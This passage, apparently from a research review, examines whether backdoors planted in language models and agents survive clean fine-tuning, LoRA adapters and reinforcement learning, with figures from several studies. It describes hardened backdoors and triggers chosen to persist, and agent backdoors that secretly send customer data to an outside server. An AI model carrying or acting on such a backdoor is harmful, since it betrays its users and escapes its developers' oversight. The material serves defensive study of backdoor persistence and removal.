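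A restaurant chain that fine-tuned this model and tested the trigger on its own reviews would find that it worked 11 percent of the time, and might conclude that the backdoor was nearly gone. But the model would still respond to the trigger 86 percent of the time on text like the original. The difference between these rates may also explain why Xu and colleagues reported in 2023 that further training did not remove such backdoors, whereas Raghuram and colleagues concluded that it does stop them from spreading to other kinds of text.

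Clean data from the backdoor's own task can be much more effective at removing it. In Cui and colleagues' first round, the clean reviews came from the same dataset as the poisoned ones, and the simple triggers nearly vanished from two of the three models. But Kurita and colleagues planted one of their BERT backdoors with the same film reviews that they later used for the clean fine-tune, and it remained 100 percent effective. Using clean data similar to the poisoned data seems to help, but it doesn't ensure that the fine-tune removes the backdoor.

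Kurita and colleagues chose rare words as triggers partly because they expected fine-tuning to overwrite a common one. Ji and colleagues checked this by using everyday words. "The" appeared 40,124 times in their 8,000 clean reviews, yet after fine-tuning, fewer than two insertions on average were enough to change the model's verdict. "Useful" appeared only 128 times and needed 3.5 insertions. The few uses of "the" in a normal sentence did not set off the trigger, because Ji and colleagues had planted it with repeated insertions.

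Opinion words faded much more. "Great" needed 8.4 insertions after fine-tuning and "bad" needed 14.8, while neutral words such as "can" and "have" needed two or three. Learning to judge reviews requires a model to change how it handles "bad" but not how it handles "the". However, "disappointed" needed only 2.6. For backdoors planted during pretraining, the choice of trigger matters at least as much. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), after SFT of a 4-billion-parameter model, an ordinary string produced the planted command within 32 attempts on 92 percent of prompts, compared with 13 percent for a rare string.

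Model size has no clear effect in these experiments. The larger FLAN-T5 model lost more of its backdoor than the smaller one, and the larger of Cui and colleagues' two Qwen models also lost more than the smaller. Among Zhan and colleagues' three models, the middle-sized one kept the most of its backdoor.

### Habits that protect old skills

Users often want a model to learn a new task without forgetting what it could already do, but two methods for this can also stop a backdoor from fading. One is replay, a common method that mixes some examples of the old task into the new training data. The other is freezing part of the model, so that training cannot change those weights.

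Cui and colleagues tested both on Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and a backdoor that they had deliberately hardened against later training. They fine-tuned the model on programming and mathematics in three ways:

| Method | ASR | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, new tasks only | 67% | 81% | 46% |
| All weights, film reviews replayed | 100% | 88% | 46% |
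| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95% | 10% |

Without protection, the model lost some of its skill at judging film reviews and a third of its backdoor. Replay restored part of the skill and all of the backdoor, although the replayed reviews were clean. Freezing kept both almost intact, but the model learned very little programming, so a user who wanted a coding assistant would probably have abandoned freezing.

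Replay does not protect every backdoor. Cui and colleagues also replayed film reviews in the second round for the ordinary triggers, which stayed at 0 percent in this model and fell from 4 to 2 percent in the Llama model. The difference makes sense because the hardened backdoor was designed so that training on clean film reviews would support it, whereas the same training had removed the ordinary triggers.

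Replay may also partly revive some other backdoors. The rate for the easily learned trigger in the same Qwen model rose from 4 to 17 percent during the second round, when the model saw programming, mathematics and replayed reviews. Cui and colleagues did not test that trigger without replay, so it is unclear which part of the data caused the rise. The result does show that a low rate after one fine-tune can rise again after the next, even if all the data is clean.

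Freezing should be less selective than replay, because it preserves whatever the frozen weights contain, including any backdoor that wasn't hardened. Cui and colleagues tested freezing only on the hardened backdoor, so its effect on ordinary ones is still only an expectation.

### Backdoors that someone has hardened

Attackers can deliberately make a backdoor much more likely to survive the kind of clean training that removes most of an ordinary one. Cui and colleagues' hardened triggers kept an attack success rate of 99 to 100 percent in all three models through both rounds of clean training, the second of which included replay. In Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, the hardened backdoor had a success rate of 74 percent after clean supervised fine-tuning, compared with 20 percent for the ordinary one. The gains were smaller in their other models, where the hardened backdoor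 kept 21 percent against the ordinary one's 8 percent in one, and 37 percent against 7 percent in the other.

Most model organisms have not been hardened against further training. A researcher who wants to study deception or a hidden trigger needs a model that shows the behaviour reliably, and can stop training once it does. Hardening takes extra work, and its only benefit is that the behaviour survives later training by someone else. It can also spoil an experiment on whether ordinary training removes a certain kind of misalignment, because the result would reflect the hardening.

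The exceptions come from researchers who study persistence. Zhan and colleagues say they will avoid releasing their trained backdoored models. But Ji and colleagues uploaded a clearly labeled backdoored model to Hugging Face to show that the site would accept it, and Hugging Face confirmed that the threat was serious.

Ji and colleagues also downloaded a model that another group had posted online. That group had planted six mathematical symbols as triggers, using a method called NeuBA that it designed to survive fine-tuning. After a fine-tune, one symbol still worked on 98.7 percent of inputs. The other five worked on between 6.5 and 29.8 percent, even though all six had gone through the same training in the same model.

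## Does LoRA preserve what full fine-tuning would overwrite?

Full fine-tuning can change any weight that a backdoor depends on. LoRA freezes those weights, so everything the parent model learned is still stored when training ends. In direct comparisons on text classifiers, planted triggers nearly always kept working after LoRA, whereas full fine-tuning removed some almost completely and left others intact. LoRA can stop a trigger from working if the adapter is large enough and its update points in the right direction, but it rarely does with ordinary settings.

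### What LoRA adds to the parent

Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a matrix to produce a new list. If the parent's matrix W has d rows and d columns, LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

Training changes only B, which has d rows and r columns, and A, which has r rows and d columns. Their product BA is the same size as W, so the software can add the two. It first multiplies BA by α/r, which is 2 if α is 16 and r is 8. The user chooses both α and the rank r, which is usually a small number such as 8 or 16. B normally starts as all zeros, so the derivative is identical to the parent until training begins.

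Full fine-tuning trains all d² numbers in W, and LoRA trains 2dr. In the large version of BERT, d is 1,024, so full fine-tuning trains 1,048,576 numbers per matrix and LoRA at rank 8 trains 16,384, or 1.6 percent as many. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, d is 4,096, so LoRA at rank 16 trains 131,072 numbers per matrix instead of 16,777,216, or 0.8 percent as many.

The small rank limits how an adapter can change a layer. The matrix A reduces the layer's input to r numbers, and the matrix B uses only those numbers. If all r are zero, the adapter adds nothing and the layer responds as it did in the parent. With rank 8 in the large BERT, the inputs for which this happens form a subspace with at least 1,016 of the 1,024 dimensions. A trigger whose effect lies entirely in that subspace passes through the layer as before, unless adapters in earlier layers have altered it.

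Deleting a separately stored adapter restores the parent exactly, because W never changed. An unmerged adapter can therefore suppress a planted behaviour but cannot erase it. If a company runs several adapters on one shared parent, a trigger that one adapter suppresses may still work with another. Merging writes W′ over W, so the new file no longer contains W, but anyone who still has the adapter can subtract it to recover the parent, apart from small rounding errors.

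### How common adapters are

LoRA is easy to use. According to the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), Hugging Face has built it into its standard software, where users can set it up with a few lines of code. Thinking Machines Lab also offers a service, Tinker, that fine-tunes open models with LoRA, so customers don't need their own hardware.

The number of public derivatives that are adapters is harder to find. The 8.8 percent that Longpre and colleagues found for 2025 is a share of all downloads in their sample, many of which were of original models. The share among derivatives of recent language models is probably much higher. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) mapped about 63,000 models on Hugging Face and found that people who adapted Llama 3 or the image generator Flux overwhelmingly used adapters, while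 only about half of those who adapted Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image generator, did so.

They do not give an exact figure for language models, and their map covers only documented models. Fewer than 30 percent of the models on the site had a listed parent model. Counts based on file type also miss any adapter that someone merged into its base model before uploading.

Laufer and colleagues found that adapters are far less likely than fully fine-tuned models to have other models derived from them. Training an adapter therefore tends to be the last change made to a model, with no later step that might weaken a backdoor further.

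Some public adapters hardly change their parent model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) sampled 80 adapters at random from Hugging Face search results for two model families. Only 6 passed its checks for the intended parent. Of those that loaded, 66 percent were made for a different parent, and another 18 percent had additions close to zero. A planted behaviour would almost certainly survive an adapter that adds so little.

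### LoRA and full fine-tuning side by side

The main direct comparison is *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, by Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024). They planted backdoors in BERT, RoBERTa (a later model of the same type) and LLaMA. The trigger, either the nonsense word "mn" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", made the model give one fixed answer. Before any clean training, every backdoor worked on more than 95 percent of triggered inputs.

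The researchers then fine-tuned each model on clean data for one of three tasks: judging short film reviews, judging product reviews, or deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. They assumed an attacker would know the task but not have the user's data, so they planted the backdoors with other datasets. They used longer reviews from IMDb for the short film review task and film reviews for the other two. The table gives the attack success rate after clean training, in percent.

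| Model | Trigger | Film reviews, full | Film reviews, LoRA | Product reviews, full | Product reviews, LoRA | Grammar, full | Grammar, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Word | 77.6 | 99.7 | 43.2 | 92.6 | 99.6 | 100 |
| BERT | Sentence | 68.2 | 100 | 27.7 | 84.2 | 100 | 100 |
| RoBERTa | Word | 13.8 | 99.7 | 46.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 |
| RoBERTa | Sentence | 9.4 | 87.1 | 20.3 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 99.8 |
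| LLaMA | Word | 33.7 | 100 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA | Sentence | 14.2 | 100 | 90.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

LoRA left at least as much of the backdoor as full fine-tuning in all 18 comparisons, and in 15 of them the trigger still worked on more than 98 percent of inputs after LoRA. After full fine-tuning, the trigger worked on less than 50 percent of inputs in eight comparisons, more than 90 percent in another eight, and somewhere in between in the other two. Switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning would therefore remove most of a backdoor in some cases but make no difference in others.

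The grammar results may overstate how much of the backdoor survived. The attacker's chosen answer was label 0, which means "ungrammatical" in this dataset, and putting "mn" into a sentence does make it ungrammatical. A model with no backdoor might therefore give the same answer because it is correct, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how often a clean model does so. Without the grammar task, LoRA still preserves the backdoor much better than full fine-tuning in most cases.

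The model's accuracy on ordinary reviews did not reveal that the trigger still worked after LoRA. On film reviews with the word trigger, the LLaMA model judged 95.9 percent of ordinary reviews correctly after LoRA and 92.2 percent after full fine-tuning. The user would have had good reason to prefer the LoRA version, even though the trigger still worked every time.

The researchers also tried the word trigger in two other 7-billion-parameter models, MPT and Vicuna, again using film reviews. After LoRA, it worked on 100 percent of inputs in both. After full fine-tuning, it worked on 32.8 percent in MPT and 98.6 percent in Vicuna. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, in which the trigger worked on 33.7 percent of inputs after full fine-tuning, so even closely related models can respond very differently to the same kind of clean training.

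A third trigger, based on sentence structure, was less durable under LoRA than the other two. It worked on 71 to 79 percent of film reviews after LoRA and on 47 to 68 percent after full fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ordinary training sentences may contain similar structures, so the clean data conflicts with the trigger. On the grammar task, the trigger worked on BERT 16.5 percent of the time after LoRA and 24.0 percent after full fine-tuning. This was the only case in the three tasks where LoRA weakened a trigger more than full fine-tuning did.

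The result of full fine-tuning depended heavily on the data used for planting. When Zhao and colleagues planted LLaMA's sentence trigger with the same short film reviews later used for clean training, the rate after full fine-tuning was 99.7 percent instead of 14.2. For BERT's word trigger, the same change in planting data lowered the rate from 77.6 percent to 45.8. LoRA left the rate at 98 percent or higher in all of these cases.

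*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) includes many of the same numbers, such as 14.19 percent for LLaMA with the sentence trigger, but according to their appendix, Luong and Chen took the results for full fine-tuning and LoRA directly from Zhao and colleagues. They did run LoRA themselves on LLaMA with the word trigger to study the effect of rescaling the adapter, and there too the attack success rate started near its maximum. The broad comparison still rests on one group's experiments.

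### Other parameter-efficient methods

Zhao and colleagues tested three methods that freeze every parent weight and train extra inputs instead. Prompt tuning trains a few artificial words, each a list of numbers, which are put in front of every text. P-tuning v1 is similar but produces these lists with a small additional network. P-tuning v2 adds trainable lists at every layer, which gives it more influence over the model.

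After prompt tuning, the word and sentence triggers still worked on at least 95 percent of inputs in all 18 combinations of model, trigger and task. After P-tuning v1, they worked on between 61 and 100 percent of inputs. After P-tuning v2, which the researchers ran only on BERT and RoBERTa, they worked on between 31 and 99.8 percent. The researchers attribute the lower rates to P-tuning v2's larger number of trainable parameters.

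The lowest of those results, 31.2 percent for BERT's sentence trigger on product reviews, is close to the 27.7 percent from full fine-tuning in the same test. P-tuning v2 reached it without changing any of the parent's weights, so suppression alone can greatly reduce the attack success rate.

Luong and Chen tested three variants of LoRA. PiSSA starts the adapter from the strongest components of the parent's matrix, DoRA trains the size and direction of the weights separately, and OLoRA starts from matrices with orthogonal directions. Across the same models, triggers and tasks, 41 of the 54 results were above 90 percent.

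Most of the exceptions involved the word trigger in BERT. On film reviews, the trigger's rate was 42.6 percent with PiSSA, 56.1 with DoRA and 35.1 with OLoRA, compared with 77.6 percent for full fine-tuning. The comparison is uneven because Luong and Chen copied the full fine-tuning figures and reported their own results as the best of several runs. A user who trained once might see less improvement. For the sentence trigger in BERT, none of the variants brought the rate below 97 percent.

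### Why LoRA leaves triggers working

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of weights each method can change. They argue that LoRA trains too few to easily break the link between the trigger and the attacker's answer.

The earlier formula for a single training step partly supports this explanation. In full fine-tuning, a clean step moves the weights against the whole clean gradient. In LoRA's first step of ordinary gradient descent, when B is still zero, the weights can move only against the part of that gradient that lies in A's r directions. If the clean and backdoor gradients conflict mostly in other directions, this step does little to weaken the backdoor. Later steps are less restricted because training also changes A.

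Luong and Chen disagree that low rank is the main cause. One argument for their view is that cancelling a trigger does not require a high rank. In a single layer, a rank-1 adapter could in principle do it if its matrix A detected the trigger and its matrix B subtracted the trigger's effect. But clean data contains no triggers, so training on it does not specifically favor this adapter. Clean training can instead strengthen the evidence for the correct answer until it outweighs the trigger's effect.

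They argue that LoRA usually fails at this because the adapter is too weak compared with the parent's matrix, and because too little of it favours the correct answer when the trigger is present. They measure a matrix's strength by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can stretch an input. In their BERT and RoBERTa models, this value was far smaller for the adapter than for the parent at every layer they show.

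Luong and Chen suggest that the adapters favour the correct answer only weakly because the parent model already classifies most reviews correctly, so they need to make only small corrections. Before any clean training, their BERT model with the word-trigger backdoor classified 76 percent of short film reviews and 86 percent of product reviews correctly.

That explanation does not fit LLaMA. The backdoored model classified only 51 percent of the short film reviews correctly, about the same as guessing, but reached 96 percent after Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA. The adapter must have greatly changed how the model classified ordinary reviews, yet the trigger still worked every time, so learning a new task well is evidently not enough to suppress a backdoor.

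### The scaling threshold

Luong and Chen calculate how large an adapter has to be to outweigh a trigger. They consider a simple classifier with one frozen matrix and one adapter. It gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest. The margin on a triggered input is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the attacker's answer, so the backdoor works as long as the margin is negative. Apart from a constant that does not affect the sign:

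margin ≥ −ρ_bd σ_pre + s ρ_eff σ_Δ

σ_pre is the largest singular value of the parent's matrix and σ_Δ is that of BA. The scaling factor s multiplies the adapter, and during training it equals α/r. The strength of the backdoor is ρ_bd, a number between 0 and 1. It measures how much of the parent's greatest possible stretch goes into pushing the triggered input towards the attacker's answer.

The effective alignment ρ_eff is the difference between two other numbers, ρ_cl − ρ_tr. The clean alignment ρ_cl measures how strongly the adapter supports the correct answer on the input without the trigger. The trigger sensitivity ρ_tr is the most that adding the trigger can take away from that support. If ρ_eff is positive, the model is certain to give the correct answer whenever s is greater than

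s* = (ρ_bd/ρ_eff) × (σ_pre/σ_Δ)

The inequality in Luong and Chen's main text makes ρ_bd a lower bound on the backdoor's strength, but the proof in their appendix requires an upper bound. The result holds if ρ_bd equals the backdoor's strength on the given input, as it does in the formula above.

The table gives calculations for four invented adapters, for a parent with σ_pre = 10 and ρ_bd = 0.4. The last column uses s = 2, which follows from a rank of 8 and α = 16.

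| Adapter | ρ_eff | σ_Δ | Threshold s* | Guaranteed margin at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, poorly aligned | 0.2 | 0.5 | 40 | −3.8 |
| Small, better aligned | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20 | −3.6 |
| Large, poorly aligned | 0.2 | 8 | 2.5 | −0.8 |
| Large, better aligned | 0.4 | 8 | 1.25 | +2.4 |

In the first row, the parent contributes −0.4 × 10 = −4 and the adapter contributes 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the total is −3.8. The user would have to scale this adapter to more than 20 times its normal strength to be sure of suppressing the trigger. Only the last adapter is certain to suppress it at normal strength.

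The trigger is guaranteed to fail above the threshold, but it might also fail below it, because the formula assumes the least favourable case that the alignment values allow. The proof covers only a single layer, whereas real models have dozens, with other operations between them.

Still, Luong and Chen saw a similar pattern in LLaMA when they trained a LoRA adapter on film reviews and then multiplied it by increasingly large factors. The attack success rate stayed close to its maximum at small and moderate factors, then dropped sharply. At a factor of 128, accuracy on ordinary reviews also fell. Scaling up an adapter after training can suppress a backdoor, but it amplifies all of the adapter's effects, including its mistakes.

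### A version of LoRA designed to forget

Luong and Chen propose regularised low-rank adaptation (RoRA), which changes LoRA in three ways to lower the threshold and get past it. At each training step, RoRA randomly switches off about a tenth of the parent's contribution, so that the adapter has to learn more of the task itself. It also penalises overlap between the adapter's directions and the parent's. After training, it scales up the adapters in the top three layers until their largest singular values match those of the parent's matrices.

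With that final scaling, s equals σ_pre/σ_Δ, and the condition for suppressing the trigger simplifies to ρ_eff > ρ_bd. This means the adapter must support the correct answer more strongly than the parent model supports the attacker's answer.

The penalty is hard to interpret as printed because it covers all of the parent's directions. If the parent's matrix has full rank, the adapter has no other directions to use, so the penalty only makes the adapter smaller. The penalty can do what Luong and Chen intend only if it covers just the parent's strongest directions.

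In tests on film and product reviews, RoRA cut the attack success rate to between 1.5 and 17.1 percent in all 12 combinations of model, trigger and task. Accuracy on ordinary reviews usually stayed within about two percentage points of LoRA's. For LLaMA with the word trigger on film reviews, the attack success rate fell from 100 to 2.3 percent and accuracy from 95.9 to 93.7 percent. Each training step took between 6 and 17 percent longer.

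RoRA did less well on the grammar task. The sentence trigger still worked on 60 percent of inputs in BERT and 75 percent in RoBERTa, and the word trigger still worked on 30 percent in LLaMA. Adding RoRA to the LoRA variants had mixed results. On LLaMA with the sentence trigger and product reviews, it lowered the trigger's success rate from 98.8 to 10.8 percent for OLoRA, but only from 98.8 to 94.4 percent for PiSSA.

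RoRA suppressed most triggers at the same ranks as ordinary LoRA, which weakens the claim that low rank prevents forgetting. It is less clear from these results what does prevent it. The next table shows the attack success rate on film reviews when Luong and Chen used only one part of the method.

| Model and trigger | LoRA | Switching off part of the parent | Penalty on overlap | All three parts |
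|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, word | 99.7% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 87.1% | 65.7% | 93.8% | 17.1% |
| LLaMA, word | 100% | 23.0% | 77.5% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 100% | 12.8% | 98.4% | 11.9% |

In three of the four cases, switching off part of the parent produces most of the improvement without any scaling after training. Making the adapter learn the task on its own seems to matter more than enlarging it afterwards. The training may also have produced a stronger adapter, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of size and alignment.

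The share of weights switched off matters. When Luong and Chen switched off 5 percent of LLaMA's parent weights instead of 10, the word trigger worked on 54 percent of inputs. At 30 percent, accuracy on ordinary reviews dropped to 88.6 percent and the attack success rate rose again. A user who does not know the trigger can measure the loss of accuracy but not the attack success rate, so they could not tell that 5 percent was too little.

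Users can apply RoRA without knowing the trigger, but those who don't suspect a backdoor have no particular reason to choose it. RoRA also leaves the parent's weights frozen, so if a user keeps the adapter separate and later removes it, the backdoor returns in full.

### When ordinary LoRA forgets

LoRA tends to preserve more of the parent model's ordinary skills than full fine-tuning does. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues (2024) trained models on programming and mathematics, then measured how well they kept their earlier abilities. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, a model scored 0.617 on those abilities with LoRA at rank 256 and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on programming instructions, the scores were 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64 and 0.414 with full fine-tuning.

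The gap nearly disappeared in mathematics. LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.616 after 20 billion tokens, and full fine-tuning scored 0.613 after 16 billion. With mathematical instructions, LoRA scored 0.567 and full fine-tuning scored 0.559. Biderman and colleagues also found that higher ranks led to more forgetting, so rank does seem to matter for ordinary skills, even if RoRA shows that a low rank does not necessarily protect a backdoor.

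*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA and fully fine-tuned models that fit the new data equally well, and found that the LoRA models lost less of their original ability to predict text. This suggests that LoRA doesn't preserve more only because it learns the new task less well.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) cites a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, which found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning when the user adapts enough layers. That result concerns how well a model learns the new task. Two models can perform equally well on the new task and still differ in how much of the old behaviour they keep, as models did in Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiments.

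The same researchers found an exception at high learning rates, where LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. The forgetting occurred alongside what they call intruder dimensions, which are strong new directions in the fine-tuned weight matrix that do not resemble any strong direction in the parent's. An adapter that produces them is no longer the small, weak addition that Luong and Chen describe, so their theory would also predict more forgetting here. Zhao and colleagues noticed that how well their triggers survived LoRA varied with the learning rate but changed little with the other settings they tested.

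*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) also reports a threshold, found in a simplified mathematical model of how a language model processes text. The analysis suggests that forgetting begins abruptly once the adapter exceeds a certain size. A second transition depends on the number of layers. The model covers forgetting in general and does not include a trigger.

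LoRA can cause more or less forgetting than full fine-tuning, even at settings that researchers chose for good performance. In one test in *Least but not Last* (2026), forgetting was 6.6 with LoRA and 5.3 with full fine-tuning, where a higher score means more forgetting. In another, it was 0.4 with LoRA and 2.7 with full fine-tuning. The LoRA variant OLoRA forgot several times as much as either method in both tests. OLoRA also weakened the word trigger in BERT more than the other variants did on film reviews, though this single case may be a coincidence.

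In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), models fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA improved on a new task but lost a substantial amount of their earlier ability. Penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for that ability recovered about 4 percentage points. If a backdoor relied on the same weights, the penalty would probably help preserve it too.

These studies show that LoRA can overwrite the effect of earlier learning, but they measured broad skills such as predicting text or answering general questions. Training on mathematics may disturb many of the computations behind those skills. A model's response to a trigger can depend on a much smaller set of computations that the new task rarely uses, so the model could lose some general ability under LoRA and still respond to its trigger every time.

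### Beyond similar classification tasks

The direct evidence on backdoors comes mostly from models that choose between two answers, and in most of the tests both the planted task and the user's task involved judging reviews. The exceptions do not change the overall conclusion much. Zhao and colleagues planted triggers in BERT with news articles and fine-tuned it on clean articles from the same four-topic dataset. The word and sentence triggers worked on more than 99 percent of inputs after LoRA and on 46 to 48 percent after full fine-tuning. The grammar task was less similar to the planted one, but its results are hard to interpret because adding the trigger may have changed which answer was correct.

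*Obliviate* (2024) addresses the wider threat of backdoors that an attacker plants, without choosing a downstream task, in models that users then adapt with parameter-efficient methods. The triggers for these backdoors still mainly change a classifier's answer. The retailer's customer-service assistant has to write whole replies, and teaching it a new conversational style may require an adapter to change the model more than adjusting how it sorts reviews would. Researchers have also used LoRA to remove the trigger response from sleeper agents, so the near-perfect survival of backdoors in the classifier tests does not extend to every planted behaviour.

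## Does reinforcement learning remove what supervised training leaves?

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. According to *TSRL* (2026), a paper on training agents, a popular way to build one is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on records of successfully completed tasks, followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could remove a backdoor that survives SFT, but in the experiments so far it mostly has not. Attack success rates (ASRs) after reinforcement learning were usually close to those before it, whether the backdoor worked on 7 percent of triggered inputs or nearly all of them.

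### A reward that never meets the trigger

A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times and compares the rewards within the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes the choices the model made in attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and those it made in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successes get an advantage of +1 and the failures get −1. If all four earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

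Reinforcement learning can directly penalise a theft command only if the model issues it during an attempt and that attempt scores below average. Ordinary tasks don't contain the trigger, so a model with a selective backdoor does not issue the command, and there is nothing to penalise. Reinforcement learning can still affect the backdoor indirectly, as clean SFT does.

Putting the trigger into the training tasks might not help either. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Malice in Agentland* that an agent can steal data and then finish the task, which earns it the same reward as an honest attempt. They suspect that rewarding finished tasks could even reinforce the theft.

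Some companies reward more than task completion. Cursor also scored Composer 2 on coding style and communication, penalised poor tool use, and added new rewards when staff noticed odd behaviour, such as writing long chains of reasoning into code comments. A grader that inspected every command could also penalise theft, but only if the trigger appeared during training.

### Three coding models through both stages

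Zhan and colleagues gave their backdoored Qwen coding models 3,000 SFT updates on clean records, then trained them with reinforcement learning on 1,600 programming tasks. The models made four attempts at a task each time. An attempt received a reward of 1 if it solved the task, partial credit if it produced a code change resembling the reference solution, and 0 if it produced no change. After 150 reinforcement learning steps, the researchers compared all three models on 100 triggered inputs for each of the two trigger placements. They also measured ordinary skill on 300 programming tasks.

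| Model | Random placement, after SFT | Random placement, after RL | First placement, after SFT | First placement, after RL | Tasks solved after SFT | Tasks solved after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 20 | 20 |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% | 20 | 27 |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% | 16 | 14 |

With random placement, all three backdoors started at 100 percent. Almost all of the drop came from SFT, and reinforcement learning (RL in the table) then changed each result by at most one percentage point. Backdoors that the researchers had hardened changed by one or two points in the same test.

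The reinforcement learning was much lighter than the SFT, however. Its learning rate peaked at 0.0000005, a hundredth of the SFT rate, and it ran for a twentieth as many steps. The sum of the learning rate over every step, a rough guide to how far the weights could move, was 0.15 for SFT and at most 0.000075 for reinforcement learning, a 2,000-fold difference.

The models may also have learned little. The 7-billion-parameter model's gain of seven tasks in 300 could be chance, and the other two did not improve. If the training barely changed the skill it was meant to teach, it is a weak test of whether such training removes a backdoor. By contrast, more SFT on unfamiliar records brought the 7-billion-parameter model down to 2 percent.

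Planting the backdoor also damaged the largest model, which solved 101 of the 300 tasks beforehand and only 20 afterwards, before any clean training. A developer who compared it with the original would probably have rejected it, and an undamaged model of that size might respond differently to both stages. Planting did not damage the two smaller models in this way, but they were never capable agents and had solved none of the tasks originally.

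All of these results also come from one kind of work, one malicious command and one scaffold (the software that passes commands and results between a model and a computer). A backdoor that made an agent write subtly bad code might be easier to remove by rewarding working code, because the bad code would sometimes earn less reward.

### Did the backdoor grow stronger?

Zhan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning sometimes increases attack success. The clearest increase for an ordinary backdoor in the main experiment was in the 30-billion-parameter model, whose attack success rate rose from 6 to 12 percent with the trigger in the first possible position. With two separate sets of 100 inputs, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in seven if the true rate had not changed.

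The researchers used the same 100 inputs both times, which allows a more precise comparison, but the result depends on which inputs changed. If all six original successes remained and six new ones appeared, a change this lopsided would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time. If two successes disappeared and eight appeared, the figure is about 11 percent. The experiment also included 12 before-and-after comparisons, counting the hardened backdoors, so one moderately unlikely result is not surprising. The same model gained only one success with random placement.

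The researchers' earlier split of the data, in which some records overlapped, gives better evidence of a rise. With the trigger in the first position, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51 to 70 percent during reinforcement learning. Nineteen extra successes are hard to attribute to the choice of test inputs, but this was a single training run, and another might have given a different result. With random placement, the rate rose only from 41 to 44 percent.

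Zhan and colleagues do not establish the cause. The models may have become better at using tools. An attack counted as successful only if the model issued a correctly formed command with the right file and address, so more reliable tool use could raise the ASR even if the response to the trigger had not grown stronger. Anthropic's researchers considered improved capability and noise as possible explanations for a slight rise they saw during safety training of their sleeper agents.

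### Backdoors that start near 100 percent

Boisvert and colleagues tested an agent much like the retailer's assistant. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, handled simulated customers' requests to change an order or return a purchase. The trigger was a bland privacy notice in a customer's record. When the agent read it, it sent the customer's details to an outside server and then carried on with the request.

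The researchers then ran GRPO on 200 retail tasks without the notice, with a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. After three passes, task success had risen from 35.4 to 45.3 percent, but the backdoor was as effective as before, with an ASR of 99.6 percent compared with 99.7 percent before the training.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found much the same with newer Qwen coding agents in *Kerkoporta*. After only 12 to 22 steps of GRPO on ordinary programming tasks, the attack success rate went from 94.8 to 96.2 percent in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 84.1 to 83.8 percent in a 9-billion-parameter one. In this study the attacker ran the reinforcement learning, to repair skills that planting the backdoor had damaged, and the smaller model's average score on a set of command-line tasks rose from 24.1 to 35.6 percent. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty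 that keeps the model close to its starting point. Zhan and colleagues used a small one, but this study used none, so a backdoor can evidently survive without it.

Neither of these experiments included a clean SFT stage before the reinforcement learning, so the backdoors were still close to full strength when it began. Only Zhan and colleagues' results are evidence about how reinforcement learning affects a backdoor that SFT has already weakened.

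Boisvert and colleagues tested clean supervised fine-tuning separately, and their backdoors survived it far better than Zhan and colleagues' did. In the customer-service setting, the attack success rate stayed above 90 percent after training on up to 5,000 clean examples. In a web-browsing agent, it stayed at 100 percent, even though the clean data came from the same collection the researchers had used to plant the backdoor.

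Light fine-tuning probably explains part of the gap. The customer-service models trained at a fiftieth of Zhan and colleagues' learning rate, and their 5,000 examples amounted to only about 300 updates. But the web agent kept its whole backdoor at a learning rate at least ten times higher than theirs, so the learning rate cannot be the only reason. Another may be the large share of poisoned data used to plant the backdoors, which was one poisoned record for every two clean ones in the customer-service models and one for every four in the web agent.

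They also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter customer-service model using LoRA at rank 8. The ASR was 100 percent after training on 500 clean examples and after 1,000. Triggers can therefore survive LoRA fine-tuning in at least one agent that uses tools, as they can in text classifiers.

### Why reinforcement learning disturbs so little

Reinforcement learning tends to preserve ordinary skills as well. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used SFT and reinforcement learning, with dozens of settings for each, to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. When the two methods reached the same performance on the new task, the SFT models had lost much more of their older abilities.

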